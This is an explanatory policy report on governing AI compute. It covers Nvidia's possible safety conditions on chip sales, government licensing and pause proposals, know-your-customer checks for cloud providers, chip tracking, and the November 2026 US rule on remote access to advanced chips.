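| Nvidia | The developer is safe enough in Nvidia's judgment | Whatever Nvidia asks for | Later deliveries, or none |
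| A government, with Nvidia checking | The developer meets a legal standard | A signed commitment or a certificate | No sale, and a fine for a seller that ships anyway |
| A public body that buys the chips | More compute would not create too much risk | Regular reviews of safety measures | The body fills only part of each order |
| Several governments together | No training run exceeds an agreed size | Chip registers, operation counts and inspections | Chips stop working, and violators lose licenses or pay fines |

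### Leaving the judgment to Nvidia

In October 2026 Bloomberg asked Jensen Huang whether he would stop supplying an irresponsible AI developer. "It's a hypothetical, but yes," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* (2026). He added that he would talk to the company first, and that Nvidia doesn't run other people's companies. He expressed willingness but didn't set out a policy, since he didn't define "unsafe", say who would check, or explain how a customer could get its supply back.

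To make safety part of its allocation policy, Nvidia would have to write a condition that customers could understand in advance. It could require any lab planning a run above 10²⁶ operations to let outside experts test its models and to send Nvidia the experts' report. Labs that refused would go to the back of the queue. Nvidia could also reward labs that did well in the tests by supplying them early, which would be valuable during a shortage. Huang already accepts parts of this. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reported that he supports outside auditors and has said that labs that can't control their models shouldn't release them.

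Nvidia can turn customers away. After it drew up a list of approved buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, more than half of its earlier customers there were no longer eligible, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers* (Dina, 2026). But checking whether a buyer might smuggle chips takes very different skills from judging whether its next model will be dangerous.

Nvidia also gives some compute directly to safety research. It has promised British universities and other institutions $250 million of computer time over five years to study safeguards and ways to control AI agents. At the recent B300 rental price of $7.19 an hour, the pledge's $50 million a year would pay for about 800 GPUs running around the clock, which is a lot for a university but very few compared with a frontier lab's fleet.

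Huang's remark is about as close as anyone has come to proposing that Nvidia itself judge safety. Nearly all researchers with detailed plans want a government or an international body to set the conditions. The forum post *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* suggests that GPUs could block models that fail a test from loading, but someone would still have to choose the test.

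The AI industry's own promises also suggest that Nvidia shouldn't judge whether other companies are safe. In September 2026 Huang and leaders of the main American AI companies signed a pledge with President Trump that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. On a natural reading, each company, including OpenAI and Nvidia, is responsible only for its own models.

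### Conditions set by government

*U.S. should use Nvidia’s powerful chips as a ‘chokepoint’* (Gordon, 2023) reports a proposal from Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who was then running the AI startup Inflection. He wanted the United States to require every user of Nvidia's chips to sign at least the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies had made at the White House in July 2023. Those companies had promised to test their models before release, invest in cybersecurity and develop ways to label AI-generated content. Nvidia could easily check for a signature, but a signature only shows that a company has promised to test its models. Suleyman also thought Congress was very unlikely to pass AI legislation.

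A stricter law would require developers to prove that their models are safe before Nvidia could ship them chips. Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* describes a system in which a register tracks advanced chips, and anyone using large numbers of them has to prove that their models meet safety and security standards. Under such a law, an independent evaluator might test a developer's models and issue a certificate, which the developer would send to Nvidia with its order. Nvidia would check that the certificate was genuine and current. It couldn't ship without a valid certificate, and the government could fine it if it did.

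Nvidia would then check each lab's certificate without repeating the assessment behind it. Because many labs rent their chips, compute providers would have to check their customers' certificates too.

The United States has tried making chip supply conditional, though for national security reasons. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 capped how many advanced chips a large middle group of countries could import. Companies in those countries could get more if they cut their supply-chain ties with China and met strict standards, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. A government could have added a safety test to these conditions. But the Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #55*, so the rule offers little evidence of how well such conditions work.

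*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes making chip exports depend on safety and building tamper-resistant modules into the chips, so that authorities could check compliance wherever a chip ended up. It treats the engineering as easier than persuading Nvidia, AMD, Intel and TSMC to take part before a law forces them to. It argues that chip companies would rather follow a single international standard than many national ones. That is plausible for a company that expects regulation, but much less so for one that thinks it can avoid it.

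### A public chip reserve

A government could also take the decision away from Nvidia by buying the chips itself. Sastry and colleagues sketch a "compute reserve" in which one or more governments would buy most or all new advanced chips at market price, then resell them or rent them out. Every six months or so, officials would review how well developers and society were managing the risks and decide how much compute to release. If they thought AI was advancing too fast, they might fill half of each order and hold the rest for at least another six months. They could recoup some of the money by using the held chips for other work, such as graphics or low-risk AI projects.

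The reserve would be expensive. At the October quarter's rate, six months of Nvidia's data-center products cost about $215 billion, not counting other companies' chips. If officials held back half, they would own more than $100 billion of hardware that was losing value as newer chips came out. The reserve also wouldn't affect the chips that labs already have.

A yearly limit on chip production would cost the government less, but it would raise prices, hurt buyers with little money and discourage investment in new factories. The present shortage supports the concern about prices. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from another Washington think tank, found that renting an H100 cost more in 2026 than several years earlier, and warned that academic researchers could be priced out. A production limit also wouldn't let officials choose who gets the chips.

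### An international pause

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) explains how governments could use a "Compute Pause Button" to stop everyone from training models above an agreed size. The paper claims that a pause would need something like this, but not that governments are ready to use it.

Governments would start by agreeing on a limit. The paper mentions two figures that often appear in regulatory proposals, 10²⁵ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster. Both are low by the standards of late 2026. Meta trained Llama 3.1 with almost 4 × 10²⁵ operations, and a cluster at the speed limit, equal to about 100,000 H100s, could perform 10²⁵ operations in three days. A panel of experts would revise the limit regularly. If a new model matched an older one's test scores with half the compute, for example,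 the panel might halve the limit.

Chip makers would give every advanced chip a digital identity when they made it, and report their output and sales to an international register. Governments would set production quotas, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration does for makers of controlled drugs, and export licenses would limit how many chips each buyer could get.

Quotas can't stop a developer from using chips it already owns, so the plan also includes licenses that expire. Each chip would count its own operations and shut down, or slow sharply, when it used up its allowance. The owner would then need a new license from a regulator, which could be delivered on a physical device if the chip had no internet connection. If each license covered 30 days of work, a 129-day training run would need five licenses per chip, and a regulator who refused the second would stop the run with less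 than a quarter of the work done.

Licensing the use of existing chips could work much faster than withholding new ones, but only if developers can't cheat. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that chip makers could add licensing to existing chips through a software update within a year, but a skilled developer might forge licenses or disable the counter that tracks a chip's use. Chips with strong physical protection would take several years to develop. Developers could also split a large training run into pieces that each stay below the limit. Limits on the connections between chips are becoming less useful too, because Google DeepMind researchers have shown that they can train models with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips.

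To enforce rules on chip supply, inspectors would have to visit data centers and compare factories' production records with their shipments. Companies that broke the rules could face fines, lose their production licenses, or lose access to the machines and software they need to make chips.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks its work. Either the chip's owner or a group of governments acting jointly could set the rules, so the same hardware could support a voluntary promise by one lab or a binding treaty.

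A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have governments find existing chips and move them into monitored buildings. It covers any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. A cluster of that size would need about 50 years to perform 10²⁵ operations, so the limit is presumably this low to stop people from hiding many small clusters and combining them.

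Countries that stayed out of an international AI agreement could undermine it. To counter this, members of the Secure Compute Agreement proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would refuse to export advanced chips to "compute havens", meaning countries with weak AI rules. The paper acknowledges that this would give excluded countries more reason to smuggle chips or develop their own.

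Since these plans appeared, leading AI labs have also called for slowing down. In September 2026 they were asking for a coordinated slowdown and independent oversight, which they said they couldn't arrange alone (Hsiao, 2026, *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs*). Huang was unpersuaded. A lab that wants a slowdown might still object to a license that can switch off its chips.

### A developer refuses an evaluation

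Suppose a lab owns 100,000 Blackwell GPUs and expects another 100,000 from Nvidia in 90 days. It is about to start a training run of 10²⁷ operations, which would take 129 days on the GPUs it has. The law requires an outside evaluation of the lab's safety measures before a run this large. The lab refuses the evaluation and starts training, so Nvidia withholds the new GPUs. The lab plans to follow this run with one twice as large.

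| | If the GPUs arrive on day 90 | If Nvidia withholds them |
|---|---|---|
| The lab finishes its first model | Day 109 | Day 129 |
| The lab finishes its second model | Day 238 | Day 386 |

The penalty has no effect for the first 90 days. It then delays the first model by less than three weeks, even if the lab could have added the new GPUs to the training run the day they arrived. The lab still trains the model that the evaluators wanted to examine. The penalty delays the second model much more, by almost five months.

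The lab could shorten that delay by moving GPUs from serving customers to training, although CNAS notes that labs short of compute have to accept drawbacks such as tighter limits on customers, higher prices or less research. It could also rent 100,000 GPUs for the second run, at a cost of about $2.2 billion. If Nvidia alone applied the condition, the lab could turn to Google's TPUs. A law that covered every major chip seller and compute provider would be much harder to get around, because a new chip factory takes two to four years to build.

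A lab that rents its GPUs is easier to stop than one that owns them, because the cloud company controls the machines and could end the lab's access within hours if its contract or the law allowed it. Anthropic, for example, owns few chips, so a cloud company could stop a dangerous training run there long before Nvidia's refusal to ship more chips had any effect.

If the law requires the evaluation only after training, a lab that refuses it already has a finished model. Withholding chips would then limit how many customers the lab could serve, but it couldn't stop the lab from using the model itself or giving it to someone else.

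Withholding a delivery works best as a threat. A lab that expects to lose five months on its next model has a strong reason to accept an evaluation that takes a few weeks, unless it expects to fail or fears that the evaluators will leak its secrets. The threat is also fairly believable during a shortage, because Nvidia can sell the chips to someone else. When sales of the H200 to China stalled in March 2026, Nvidia switched manufacturing capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips, which OpenAI, Google and others had already ordered, according to CNAS.

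The 100,000 withheld GPUs would probably go to another lab. The total amount of AI compute would stay the same, and that lab would train its next model sooner. This would make AI safer only if that lab were more careful than the lab that refused.

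## What would know-your-customer checks on computing power involve?

To favor careful labs over careless ones, Nvidia would need to know which lab will use each chip, but its orders often come from server makers or cloud companies. Banks face a similar problem when money moves through intermediaries, and they use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to address it. Many plans for governing compute borrow this approach, in which the seller verifies who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product, both before and after the sale.

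### From bank accounts to GPUs

Suppose a man asks an American bank to open an account for his car-wash company. The bank checks his identity papers and the company's registration. It then looks for beneficial owners, meaning anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it, because the man may be acting for someone else. Next it rates the risk. A car wash takes in a lot of cash, so the bank may ask where the money comes from. Once the account is open, the bank watches for changes, such as deposits that triple while payments to the water company stay the same. If it finds no innocent explanation, it reports the activity to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit.

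*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government make compute providers take the same steps. A provider would ask for the customer's registration, directors and tax number, and for the names, birth dates, nationalities and home addresses of its beneficial owners, then check these details against government registers. It would also ask what the compute is for and, if the customer plans to sublet it, who else will use it.

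The provider would rate a customer's risk by comparing the customer with a profile written by the government. Being on a sanctions list, having strong ties to a country of concern or using money from an unclear source would count against a customer. So would requesting far more compute than today's leading models need, though a legitimate American lab could also make such a request.

After signing the contract, the provider would check whether the customer was using the chips for their stated purpose. If a customer had promised to run a finished model for the public, but its chip usage looked like training a new one, it would have to explain the difference. The provider would report high-risk customers to the government and keep records of every large request it granted or refused.

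### Who would be checked, and by whom

Egan and Heim would apply these checks only to customers whose total computing use, measured in operations, passes a threshold. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate the total without looking at a customer's work. Providers would get warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off anyone who reached it without completing the checks.

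With a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a customer renting 100,000 Blackwell GPUs would trigger the first warning after six days and the second after ten, and would cross the threshold on day 13. That leaves little time to trace an owner hidden behind several holding companies. But customers have to negotiate an order that large with a sales team, so the provider can finish its checks before it turns on any of the chips. The warnings are more useful for a customer that adds chips gradually.

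Egan and Heim suggested starting with the compute used to train GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, and expected only a handful of customers to reach that level. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which the same 100,000 GPUs would pass in under three days. Egan and Heim wanted regular reviews of the threshold for this reason. Reviewers would have to raise it as ordinary training runs grow to keep the scheme small, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. A lower threshold would mean checking more customers, which could get expensive. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022.

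Customers can also try to stay below the threshold by dividing their work among several cloud providers. Some people do something similar with banks, which must report transactions above $10,000 in a day. They split their money into smaller deposits, a crime known as structuring. Egan and Heim want cloud providers to share customer information, but this may break antitrust law because the providers are competitors, so they ask the government for guidance on what is allowed. Providers could also use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that shows two companies which customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

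A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme, with the power to fine providers and order them to suspend a customer. It might also pay whistleblowers. Banking history suggests that the fines matter. Regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston had to pay $500,000. Penalties have grown since then. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the Treasury's $1.3 billion fine against TD Bank in 2024 for KYC failures.

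If the United States alone required these checks, customers who valued secrecy could rent computing power in other countries. Egan and Heim therefore want the United States to persuade Europe, Japan and other partners to adopt matching rules, and later to set up an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets know-your-customer standards for banks and names countries that fall short. As a last resort, the United States could withhold chips from countries or companies that refused to take part.

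### Why check tenants rather than chip buyers

Egan and Heim preferred checks on customers who rent compute because a seller can't take back an exported chip or control its use. A buyer can also combine many small purchases into one large cluster. A cloud provider can see how much computing power a customer uses and can cut off access. A rule for clouds could therefore let a Chinese university rent a few GPUs while stopping a military contractor from renting 10,000. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese use of American clouds because they thought it would cost American companies business and encourage China to build its own clouds.

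Checks on customers wouldn't cover companies that train models on their own chips, as Google, Meta and SpaceXAI mostly do. Egan and Heim suggest that these companies could monitor their own use and keep the same records. Self-monitoring is a weak check, though, so the companies would need outside auditors.

### What a cloud can learn without reading customers' data

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives compute providers four roles: protecting AI models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers tell them, and enforcing rules. How much a provider can do without looking at customers' code and data varies a good deal, even within a role.

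| Task | Information needed | Possible without reading customers' data? |
|---|---|---|
| Protect models from thieves | Who enters the building and the network | Yes, against ordinary criminals, but not against a determined state |
| Keep records | Names, payments and chip-hours | Yes, and providers already do |
| Verify a customer's identity | Company papers, owners, bank details | Probably, though customers can fake some of it |
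| Verify the size and type of a job | Chip-hours, power use, traffic between chips | Probably, for very large jobs |
| Verify the training data or a safety test | The customer's code and data | Not yet |
| Cut off a customer | The account and the violation | Yes |
| Block one particular model | Which model is running | Not yet |

Internet traffic and the behavior of its machines both help a provider tell whether a customer is training a model or serving users. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular patterns of traffic between them. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues describe, software trained on records from an MIT supercomputer could tell ten designs of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. Real data centers are messier than the settings for such research, where researchers often run the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware. Even a 5%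 error rate could be too high, because a provider that checked 1,000 harmless jobs might report 50 of them to the government by mistake. A customer could also disguise a training run, though this would probably slow it down.

Chip-hours don't show whether a lab tested its model properly, which is what a safety regulator would most like to know. A possible solution is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that can sign a statement about the work done there without revealing anything else about that work. Nvidia has built one into its GPUs since the H100, but in 2024 nobody had fully proved that the method works for checking AI models in commercial data centers. Until someone does, a cloud provider could at most ask for an outside evaluator's certificate.

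Privacy is a common objection. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an argument from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, that KYC for clouds conflicts with privacy rules. Heim and colleagues answer that European privacy law mainly protects people, whereas the customers who train frontier models are companies. This answers the objection well for chip-hours, but less well for the home addresses of a company's owners. KYC is also harder to apply to many small, automated requests to a finished model than to a large customer with a long training contract, as *Beyond Training* (2026) notes.

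### The American rules behind these proposals

Both papers built on measures the US government had already started. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers, because hackers were renting servers under false names. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told cloud companies to also report any foreign customer that trained an AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and told owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' locations. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring identity checks for foreign cloud customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to American developers of frontier models and let officials stop a training run.

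The Commerce Department had not finalized its rule when Biden left office, and Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, though he left his own 2021 order in place. That March, the Treasury also exempted American companies from a new requirement to report their beneficial owners, which Egan and Heim had hoped would help expose shell companies. The government returned to the issue of cloud access in November 2026 with an export rule on the remote use of chips.

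### The seller's view and the cloud's view

A chip seller makes its main check once, before delivery. It can see who is paying, where the chips are supposed to go and what the buyer says they are for. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates such checks, when thorough, as moderately effective. The checks can reveal a hidden owner before a chip leaves the country, but not what happens to the chip afterward.

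The seller's information about the final owner is often secondhand, because many chips pass through server makers, distributors and small resellers. Under US export rules, Nvidia generally isn't liable for a reseller's actions unless it knew the reseller planned to divert the chips. But Nvidia must ask questions when it sees warning signs, and it can't protect itself by avoiding the answers.

Nvidia can refuse a buyer's next order, but it has no switch to turn off chips that are already running. The company said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and ..." because hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025).

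A cloud company is better placed than a chip seller to stop a bad tenant, though the seller is better placed to keep chips away from a bad owner. The cloud company may know less than the seller about where its chips came from but much more about who is using them. It can check a tenant before the contract starts and again when the tenant asks for more computing power, and it can cut off access at any time. But it can't retrieve a model that the tenant has already trained and copied elsewhere, a tenant it turns away may find another cloud, and it loses rent whenever it refuses someone.

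### Tracking chips after the sale

A chip registry would record every change of owner, including resales the original seller doesn't see. Plans for an international pause also rely on one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a registry as feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen plants made advanced chips in 2023. As of 2026, American officials have only parts of such a registry. Avellar and Grunewald explain that export filings show what companies shipped, but not what is in a given building now. Some foreign data centers with advance approval must keep inventories and report on them twice a year.

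Location verification would show whether a registered chip had moved. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic puzzle that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 5 milliseconds, round trip, the chip can be at most 750 kilometers away. An answer from Shenzhen, in southern China, would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow answer doesn't prove that the chip has moved, because network traffic also causes delays, and the method can't easily distinguish Singapore from neighboring Malaysia. The method is still harder to fool than GPS or an internet address, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

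Avellar and Grunewald would use timing for routine checks and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Inspectors can be fooled too. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men linked to Supermicro of conspiring to smuggle servers to China. The alleged scheme used dummy machines with copied labels and serial numbers to stand in for servers that had already been shipped. A dummy couldn't have solved the puzzle. Inspectors could also ask an owner to send back a few randomly chosen chips at short notice, which would be difficult if the chips were in another country.

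Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the main tool of this kind in use. The company first offered it as an optional way for data centers to spot overheating or idle GPUs. The operator installs a small program on each machine, which sends readings to Nvidia. Nvidia says the program can't change settings and collects only data about the machines. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems, the GPU also signs a report proving that it is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its basic software. Fleet Intelligence doesn't offer this feature on older chips such as the H100 and H200. The software estimates which country a GPU is in from the time it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers, according to TechInformed's summary of a Reuters report.

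By November 30, 2026, Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Nvidia. Even if all of them were Blackwells, they would equal only about 1% of the AI compute that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia's new requirement for foreign neoclouds could raise that share quickly, because buyers have a strong reason to agree. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes an executive at a server company with customers in Malaysia who would gladly promise to install Fleet Intelligence if that helped get orders approved. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would legally require location checks.

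A smuggler can choose not to install Fleet Intelligence. The lack of reports would look suspicious only if Nvidia had a record of the chip and expected reports from it, so the program would work much better with a registry. Fleet Intelligence also only reports problems. *5G CATS* (2026) proposes hardware that would itself act against a chip outside its permitted area, which is close to the switch that Nvidia refuses to build. Huang told the Senate that he had come to recognize that "no company alone can stop smuggling."

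Nvidia could also use the readings to decide which orders to fill first. If a neocloud asks for 10,000 more GPUs while a third of its existing ones sit idle, Nvidia could find out and move the order back in the queue. There is no evidence that Nvidia does this, but a neocloud might reasonably want a written promise that it won't.

### A shell company places an order

Suppose a company registered in Dublin eight months ago orders 1,000 servers, containing 8,000 Blackwell GPUs, from a server maker. The servers will go to a data center in Portugal, whose operator will rent them out on the company's behalf. The company doesn't mention that it has promised them all to one AI lab. That lab is on the US Entity List, so companies need a license to supply it with American technology. Suppose also that the law applies this requirement to rented compute, as Egan and Heim recommend.

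| Check | If the lab secretly owns the Dublin company | If the lab is only a tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia checks the server maker | Misses it | Misses it |
| The server maker checks the buyer's registration | Misses it | Misses it |
| The server maker traces the buyer's owners | Catches it if the search is thorough | Misses it |
| A registry records the new owner | Misses it | Misses it |
| Fleet Intelligence confirms the location | Misses it | Misses it |
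| The operator checks its tenant | Catches it if the operator is honest and thorough | Catches it if the operator is honest and thorough |
| An auditor checks the operator | Can catch it even if the operator is helping | Can catch it even if the operator is helping |

The location check finds nothing wrong because the chips are where they should be. Tracing the company's owners reveals the lab only if the lab is one of them. The server maker might wonder how such a young company can afford 8,000 GPUs, but the AI boom has produced plenty of young companies with large loans. To find a hidden tenant, the server maker would have to ask who would rent the machines, as Nvidia reportedly now asks neoclouds.

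The operator has the best chance of stopping the lab. If it identifies the lab before switching on the GPUs, the lab gets no compute from them. If the lab signs up under a false name and passes the first check, the operator can check again when the usage warnings arrive. At 40% of their rated speed, 8,000 Blackwells would take about 161 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the warnings would come around days 80 and 129. An operator that identified the real customer on day 80 could stop the run halfway, although the lab might already have copied the partly trained model.

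If the operator is helping the lab, someone else has to check the operator's records. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits that compare a cloud's computing capacity with what it has supplied to each customer. Nobody yet uses such audits to enforce export controls. In Portugal, the auditor would find 8,000 GPUs in use and would check who was paying for them.

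## How do export rules make chip sellers enforce public policy?

Until November 2026, a Chinese lab could usually rent GPUs in Portugal openly, with little need for a shell company. American export law restricted who could receive advanced chips, but not who could use them over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, concluded in 2009 that selling computing power through a cloud was not an export. It reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

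*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) describes official guidance from June that a company headquartered in China needs a license to receive advanced chips anywhere outside the United States. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore couldn't buy even one H100 without a license, but it could rent 10,000 of them from a nearby data center.

A rule in force since November 19 closes much of this gap. It requires a license for the chips themselves, so the company that ships them has to find out who will use them. The US government has little direct power over a Malaysian cloud company, but that company will probably want more American chips. The rule still doesn't treat renting as an export. The House has passed a bill that would extend export law to remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

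### What the rule requires

The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the main test in a guide for clients, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A company needs a license to ship advanced chips if it has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that they will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran. TPP, or total processing performance, is the government's measure of a chip's power. A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so the Malaysian subsidiary is covered.

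In export law, a seller has "knowledge" that something will happen if it is certain of it or aware of a high probability of it. Officials can infer that awareness if the seller deliberately avoided finding out. The rule requires exporters, data centers and foreign chip factories to "perform robust due diligence on their customers", including indirect owners (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

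Data centers count together toward the limit if they are "linked", meaning they share resources, balance workloads and copy data over a network as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't stay under the limit by spreading Chinese customers across several linked buildings. All the Chinese customers also appear to count together, so ten startups renting 100 H100s each would put a data center over the limit, although none of them would have close to a frontier cluster. The outcome is less clear if one tenant rents 700 H100s from each of three unrelated clouds and connects them itself, because the clouds might not know about each other.

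The duty also continues after the sale. If a data center opens with only Japanese tenants and later gives Chinese companies more than 12,000,000 TPP, that change of use needs a license, even if the current owner of the chips had no part in the original export. The rule also covers chips inside foreign-made servers, because it doesn't allow the usual exemption from US export law for foreign products with a small share of American content.

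A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the tenants are, because officials see a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. A seller could therefore ship GPUs to a Microsoft data center in Malaysia without a license, but would need one to supply a Malaysian competitor.

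The rule also requires more checking by chip factories. A factory must already presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-center chips unless the US government has approved the designer. The rule narrows the evidence a factory can use to show otherwise, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license for those services. If they don't, they "face future export restrictions". Their chips arrived before the rule existed, so the main risk is losing future deliveries. Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's claims about the legal status of these older arrangements contestable.

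The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule as an "interim final rule", which took effect before the public could comment. Comments are open until January 19, 2027, less than a month before the 90 days run out, so an operator would be unwise to wait for changes. BIS may also find the rule harder than usual to explain, since its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

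### What 12 million TPP amounts to

To find a chip's TPP, one multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. If the chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP.

The threshold is therefore equal to about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800). In 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in training, each has a peak speed of about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% of that speed, in a year of 31.5 million seconds, they would perform:

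760 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.5 million ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is about a tenth of 10²⁶ operations, the size of training run that President Biden's 2023 order told cloud companies to report. A Chinese lab that stayed at the limit would need more than ten years to finish such a run and four years to match the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1.

The rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for companies from the listed countries to train advanced models on American chips, but its threshold is low enough to cover much more than that. TPP measures how powerful the chips are regardless of their use, so 800 H100s answering questions for a Chinese shopping site count the same as 800 H100s training a new model. The rule exempts commercial recommenders, presumably the systems that choose which videos or products a person sees.

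There are reasonable arguments for a low limit. If the limit were 100,000 H100s, a lab could rent 90,000 from each of several clouds and do frontier research on all of them. Labs also need compute for experiments and for serving users, as well as for final training runs. Efficient developers can also train capable models with relatively few chips. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for the main training run of its V3 model in 2024, which 760 H100s could perform in about four months. Still, the threshold makes more sense as a general limit on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers than as a limit on frontier training.

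The number of GPUs that fit under the threshold also shrinks as chips improve. It is about 330 for the B200 and about 220 for the B300, which is especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic (13,500 × 4 = 54,000 TPP each). At the $7.19 an hour that Faisal cites, 220 B300s would rent for about $14 million a year, a small contract for a large cloud company.

### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, the Trump administration had said only that it would not enforce the rule, so the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies weren't sure which parts still applied. The rule's original text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 15, 2025), also introduced controls on the weights (the adjustable numbers) of some advanced AI models, and those controls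 are now gone too. Exporters never had to follow most of the rule, because their compliance date was May 15, 2025, according to *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*.

The Diffusion Rule would have involved the government much more directly in allocating chips. It would have capped most countries' imports, exempted 18 close allies, and barred most sales to arms-embargoed countries. A buyer outside the embargoed countries could have bought up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without the purchase counting toward its country's cap. Officials in 2025 evidently considered that a small order. The new threshold is less than half as high, but it applies to Chinese companies' use of a data center rather than to a buyer's yearly purchases.

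Critics of the Diffusion Rule, including Nvidia, disliked having the US government decide how many chips a friendly country could have. The new rule has no national limits, so a cloud company in Poland or India can buy as many GPUs as it can get if its tenants are acceptable. Nvidia, the server makers and the distributors must now do much of the work of checking those tenants.

### Nvidia's limit came first

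Nvidia had begun restricting cloud companies' Chinese business before the government did. *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Nvidia more than halved its list of approved Asian buyers in July. On November 3 the *Financial Times*, citing five people familiar with the matter, reported that Nvidia was telling cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. The limit applied only to new contracts, and Nvidia's sales staff passed it on verbally, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the limit at the time.

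At the time, no American law stopped a foreign cloud from renting all its GPUs to ordinary Chinese companies, so Nvidia's limit was a clear case of private governance. But Nvidia probably expected the public rule. A few days before it came out, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the department had nearly finished it. A cloud company that signed a three-year contract with a Chinese tenant in October might have been unable to honor it, leaving Nvidia with a customer in trouble.

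Nvidia didn't put the limit in writing, so it's unclear what it measures. News reports describe it as a share of a cloud's services, revenue or GPUs. Suppose a cloud rents 450 B300s to Chinese companies at $7.19 an hour and 550 older H200s to everyone else at $5. Chinese companies use 45% of its GPUs but provide 54% of its revenue, so the cloud is within the limit if it applies to GPUs but over it if it applies to revenue. Leaving the limit unwritten does help Nvidia, because a written policy against Chinese tenants could be useful evidence for the Chinese regulator that imposed the Mellanox conditions.

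The public rule restricts large clouds more than Nvidia's limit does, and small clouds less. A cloud with 100,000 B200s could have rented 49,000 of them to Chinese companies under Nvidia's limit, but now needs a license to rent them more than about 330. A cloud that rents all of its 400 H100s to Chinese companies breaks Nvidia's limit but stays well below the public threshold.

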